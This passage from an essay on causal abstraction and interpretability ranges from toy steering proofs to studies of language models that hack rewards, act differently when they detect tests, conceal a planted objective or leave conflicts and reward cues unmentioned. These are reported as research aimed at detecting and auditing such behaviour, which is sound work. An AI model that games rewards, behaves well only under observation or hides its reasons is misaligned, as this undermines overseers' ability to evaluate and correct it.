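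The coin game illustrates the idea of the proof in simplified form. The right action is to jump if both the coin and the wall are in view. Suppose that one layer of a network holds a single number h, which is −3 for an empty scene, −2 for a wall alone, −1 for a coin alone and 1 for both, and that the agent jumps if h is positive.

An unlikely algorithm first computes d, which is 1 if exactly one of the two objects is in view and 0 otherwise. It then jumps if there is a coin and d = 0. This gives the right action in all four scenes. Nothing suggests that the network computes d, but we can still make the algorithm and the network match.

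1. Label each of the four activations with its value of d and its scene. This is possible because every scene has a different activation.
2. List the new labels that an interchange intervention can create by taking d from another scene.
3. Work out which action the algorithm takes for each new label.
4. Assign each new label to an unused value of h that makes the network take the same action.

| d | Scene | h | Action | Occurs in normal play |
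|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | −3 | wait | yes |
| 1 | wall | −2 | wait | yes |
| 1 | coin | −1 | wait | yes |
| 0 | coin and wall | 1 | jump | yes |
| 1 | empty | −4 | wait | no |
| 0 | wall | −5 | wait | no |
| 0 | coin | 2 | jump | no |
| 1 | coin and wall | −6 | wait | no |

To "set d to 0" in a scene with only a coin, we look up the new label and change h from −1 to 2. The agent jumps, as the algorithm predicts. Every other intervention also succeeds, because we chose the values of h to make that happen. The map contains all the information about the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce both actions.

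The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It assumes that the possible inputs can be counted, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions when the map was flexible and non-linear. Such models cannot do the task, so a perfect score from this kind of map is not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

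### Narrowing the field

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps became more accurate during training at roughly the same time as the model learned the task, while a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally explain why it should favour linear maps.

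*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason from neuroscience to favour linear maps. If a linear map can read some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. The paper also notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that plays a causal role but has a non-linear representation. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. The Heist agent is another reason for caution, because a channel's level helped determine which object the agent went for. Linear maps can also give wrong answers, as Makelov and colleagues showed with dormant pathways.

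Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation only because it needs one more unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two explanations that are mirror images of each other and equally small, so we cannot choose between them by simplicity.

One can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Whether channel 55 encodes a goal or a belief doesn't matter if the purpose is to redirect the mouse. But someone who claims to have found the algorithm a network actually uses needs evidence that rules out the others. There can be a real difference to find, because small changes in training sometimes lead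 networks to use quite different algorithms for the same arithmetic task, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts.

Prediction on new cases is a more demanding test. A map that captures how the network works should still apply to a new scene, whereas a lookup table like the one for the coin game has no entry for it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

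Researchers have already run a few tests of this kind on the maze agent. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener to reach the cheese, and subtracting it did not work for every cheese location. Both should have happened if the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, whereas the belief reading fits both results. It also fits the poor results of editing channel 55 far from the top right, because the mouse often ignores real cheese there too. But the researchers knew most of these results before anyone proposed the belief reading in detail. The lamp experiment would be a fairer test, since the belief reading would fail if the channels' response to the cheese changed with the colour of the lamp.

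## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The maze agent chooses among a few moves, and a researcher can choose where to put the cheese. A language model chooses one token at a time, but people usually want to know why it wrote a whole answer or made a series of tool calls, such as running a program and reading the result. Each token it writes becomes part of what it observes next, so the difficulties of closed-loop testing arise even when the model only produces text.

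Changing one thing at a time is also harder with language models. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only the coin's position, whereas changing a fact in a written prompt means rewriting a sentence, which may also alter the tone or apparent purpose of the request. Tools sometimes allow a more controlled experiment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. To find out why, they used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects a particular output. The network had already computed an answer ending in 91 while processing the question, and its reported answer depended more on this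 earlier result than on the tool's.

A language model may also represent something that a mouse in a maze has no use for, namely that its situation is a test.

### Whose turn it is in Tic-Tac-Toe

Experimenters regain some control by using a board game. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe from written descriptions of the board. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could compute the best moves in all of them. Their strongest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, chose a best move 8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 72 per cent afterwards.

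The study used two measures of how training changed the network's activations. The first was an F-statistic, which is large when a property of the board, such as whose turn it is, cleanly separates the positions along the main axis of a two-dimensional map of layer 12. The second was the score of a probe on a middle layer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Property | Separation before | Separation after | Probe before | Probe after |
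|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Training therefore changed how prominent each kind of information was, but not how well a probe could read it. A reader who saw only the first two columns might conclude that the model learned to play by relying less on whose turn it was and more on the stage of the game.

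Nagar and Tan tested the turn direction by steering. They took the difference between the average activations for positions with X to move and with O to move, and added multiples of it at each of six layers while the model wrote its answer. X's moves are numbered 1 to 9 and O's 10 to 18, so a model that had switched sides would answer with a number from the other range. This never happened at any layer or strength. Random directions of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, which shows that edits of this size could affect the answer.

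The direction alone is therefore not enough to change whose move the model plays. The model must still use the turn somehow, since it answers from the right range. The prompt includes whose turn it is, so the later layers may get this information from there again, which would be another example of redundancy.

To find where the model selects a move, Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board has a single best move, which is different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board in the pair.

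| Intervention | Times the model played the other board's best move |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 |
| Patch at layer 25 of 28 | 66 of 100 |
| Patch at layer 13, 17 or 21 | behaviour unchanged |

Patching in activations from an unrelated board at layer 25 moved the prediction in only 12 cases. The paper doesn't make clear which square the prediction moved to in these cases. If it was the paired board's best square, the control works as intended. If it was the unrelated board's own best square, 12 is surprisingly low, because patching a layer that already holds the chosen move should transfer the unrelated board's move too.

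The patching result also reveals less about the turn than the paper suggests. Nagar and Tan point out that the turn becomes prominent again in the late layers, but these patches cannot show what the turn does, because the same player is to move in both boards of every pair. Layer 25 is close to the output, and patching there resembles editing the Sokoban agent's next-action channels, which is almost the same as choosing the move. The experiment shows at which layer the choice reaches the answer position, but the network may work out the move in earlier layers, at the tokens that describe the board.

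The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this text is not a reliable record of how it chooses its answer. On a board with one O and six empty squares, it wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, then played an optimal move.

### What a model reports and what it does

Unlike the mouse, a language model can also be studied by asking it about itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether a model's answers and behaviour depend on the same directions. They steered four open-weight models with the same vector at the same strength, once while the model filled in a questionnaire about risk and once while it performed a risk-taking task.

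The nine methods for making the vectors used four kinds of material: instructions for the task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of a risk-taking character, and general personality profiles that never mention risk. The table shows the number of combinations of model, method and test in which a vector had more effect than random directions.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
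|---|---|---|
| Character descriptions and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | within the random range |
| Task instructions | weak | weak |

Much of the apparent exception in the last row came from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions that mostly represent words for quantities, the instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent.

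They then summed two vectors, one that changes the model's behaviour and one that changes its self-report. In 91 per cent of cases, reported and actual risk-taking rose or fell together. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases, up from 8.5 per cent. A researcher who tested a "risk-taking direction" only with a questionnaire would therefore learn little about the model's choices.

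The name given to the vectors that change behaviour may also be too broad. Because they come from choices in the task, they might push the model towards certain options, like the commands in the previous section, instead of making it more willing to take risks in general. A good test would be whether a vector made from one task raises risk-taking in a very different one. The study also covers only one trait, and self-report and behaviour might be more closely linked for others.

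### A signal that accompanies cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by finding the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of rollouts (recorded attempts) across three open models and three agent benchmarks. Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that "accompanies" reward hacking. It reports that probes for this signal catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data.

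Goodfire checked what the direction represents by looking for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and little else. Another is about a network that passed an image-conversion task by hiding the information it would need later. These texts are very different from code exercises, which makes it less likely that the direction represents a quirk of the training examples. But Hilton's warning about the CoinRun agent also applies here, because the texts that activate a direction most may not be typical of what activates it.

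Neither these texts nor accurate detection can show whether the signal causes the cheating, because the signal might instead reflect a shortcut the network has already taken. Something similar seems to have happened with the rigged tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of deception in the activations only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave the conflicting answer, and they concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

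A causal test of Goodfire's direction would subtract it from the model's activations, beginning at the start of each task, and count both hacks and honest solutions. Subtracting random directions of the same length would serve as a control. If hacks and honest solutions both fell, the edit might only have made the model worse at the tasks. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so the direction may partly represent that the task is a test.

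A detector tested where hacking is common may also look better than it would where hacking is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of hacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest rollouts. If half of all rollouts contain a hack, 95 per cent of the probe's alarms are correct. If only 1 per cent do, 15 per cent of the same probe's alarms are correct.

### Evaluation awareness as a confounder

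A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is in a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the results of Anthropic's existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

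This creates a problem for any direction that seems to reduce bad behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 40 per cent of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If p is the share of cases it treats as tests, its overall cheating rate is (1 − p) × 40 per cent. The table compares two directions that look equally good in the laboratory.

| Steering | Cases treated as tests, in the laboratory | Cheating in the laboratory | Cheating in obviously real use |
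|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Along a direction that raises suspicion of a test | 90% | 4% | 36% |
| Along a direction that lowers willingness to cheat | 50% | 4% | 8% |

I assume here that an unsteered model never mistakes obviously real use for a test, and that a steered model does so only 10 per cent of the time. A researcher with only the laboratory results might call both directions "honesty".

 

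Subtracting an awareness vector may change more than the model's recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that when Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness and related concepts, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but there was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Awareness of tests may have been restraining only some of these behaviours, or the edit may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, regardless of whether it recognised a test. Even with the edit, misalignment rates stayed below those of unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

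Researchers often check an awareness direction by measuring how well it predicts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) validates its steering vectors by how well they separate two classes of prompt, and plots how far each score is from chance (0.5). On that plot, a direction that scores 0.2 because it ranks the prompts backwards looks as good as one that scores 0.8. The sign matters, as the example of the robot policy π0.5 showed.

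A direction can also change what a model says without predicting it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the direction at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7. But the correlation between a prompt's reading along the direction and how much the model's answer mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the models it was no higher than for random directions.

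When Heidari and colleagues steered models along the same direction, the models' mention of tests nevertheless rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In the Olmo models, the effect of steering grew at each of the later stages of training, but comparing the directions did not reveal this growth, because the cosines between stages were at least 0.998. These experiments measured only what the models wrote about tests, and the results on risk are a reason not to assume that their other behaviour changed too.

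### Measuring awareness in Anthropic's audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to Opus 4.6. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, a second rebuilds the vector from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often contain false details about the prompt, so the researchers look for themes that recur across tokens.

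They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. By comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

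The 5 per cent threshold is loose. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 14 per cent. If one description in a thousand mistakenly referred to a test, the any-of-50 rule would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. It moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and it stayed level or fell when they made prompts more realistic. They could not check the measure directly because there is no independent record of how the model represented the situation.

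Newer system cards report higher rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures from Anthropic's automated audits: 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A transcript counts if a judge model gives it at least 6 out of 10, a score that means readings of the activations connect test awareness to a concrete choice.

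The judge only interprets readings and does not change anything in the network, so this standard is less causal than it sounds. jaisood argues in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that a description can name an influence without showing that it changed the outcome. cheema complains that the system card says little about how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model's awareness and its effect on behaviour can differ a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

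The effect is easier to measure by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57 to 53 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the result is also relevant to the 43 per cent figure.

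peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. The sentence may also act as a hint to behave well, apart from what it implies about a test. A useful control would say that the work is real and that someone will review the agent's conduct.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a test remains representative if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, because the same task will raise the same suspicion in real use. Cues that occur only in tests are a problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to such cues from one that uses them to pursue different aims in different settings. The two models behave identically during evaluation, so more tests with the same cues cannot distinguish them, just as more CoinRun levels with a coin beside a wall cannot show whether the agent relies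 on the coin or the wall.

### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can test their methods on a model whose unusual behaviour has a known origin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained in two stages. The first stage used synthetic documents about an invented study of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

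An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits were reward-model biases. With an NLA, the agent could do this without access to the training data, which it could not do reliably with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate. They revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them.

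The NLA's advantage depended on which data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the first-stage data, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA did not help. When it could search data from both stages, it looked mainly at the later data, and the NLA raised its success rate. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models, while the output of one trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. An investigator who did not already know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier layer. The researchers had also extended the grading rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. That correction is fair, but it makes the success rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

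Success here means finding the knowledge that the researchers planted, but finding it does not show that it produces the behaviour. The second stage trained the 47 habits directly, so the model might add chocolate to recipes out of habit, not because it has stored the idea that reward models give chocolate higher scores. The five biases that the model only read about are a better test because training never taught it to act on them. An even better test would be to edit the stored idea and check whether all the habits weaken together.

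Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an edit of this kind in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a system prompt showing that even numbers earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward was certainly the cause, and it appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the difference into a steering vector and added it at one token of the prompt. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

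### Using a detector without a causal account

Google DeepMind's team argues that interpretability can be useful without fully explaining a network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task with a measurable result that bears on safety, and its summary advises trying simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering before complex ones. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected probes built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but this expectation turned out to be mostly false. The team credits the field's successes to a "highly-incomplete but useful" understanding of models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, team leader Neel Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

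This position seems sound for monitoring. The features of π0.5 that pushed the robot's arm the wrong way still helped to detect failures. Goodfire suggests using its probes to pause a run during a hack and to find broken training tasks so that they can be repaired. Both uses need only a signal that reliably occurs with hacking.

Other uses of the signal require a causal account. If developers penalise the signal during training, the model may learn to hack without producing it, and only a causal account would indicate whether the signal is a necessary step in hacking or a by-product. A detector that relies on correlation can also fail when the situation changes, and its past accuracy is a poor guide to which changes will make it fail.

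*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who judge their methods by performance will end up keeping whatever beats simpler alternatives, even if it explains nothing. It faults NLAs because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. This criticism is too harsh on the odd-number experiment, where editing the description changed the answer in the expected direction, but it is fairer for descriptions that no one has tested by intervention.

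The pragmatic position accepts causal evidence. Its leading example, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, relies on an intervention, and Nanda (2025) uses it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple steering can work better than complex methods. The intervention was enough to show that a score of 0 per cent could not be taken at face value. Anthropic would also have to know what else the steering vector changed before it could treat 8 per cent as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.
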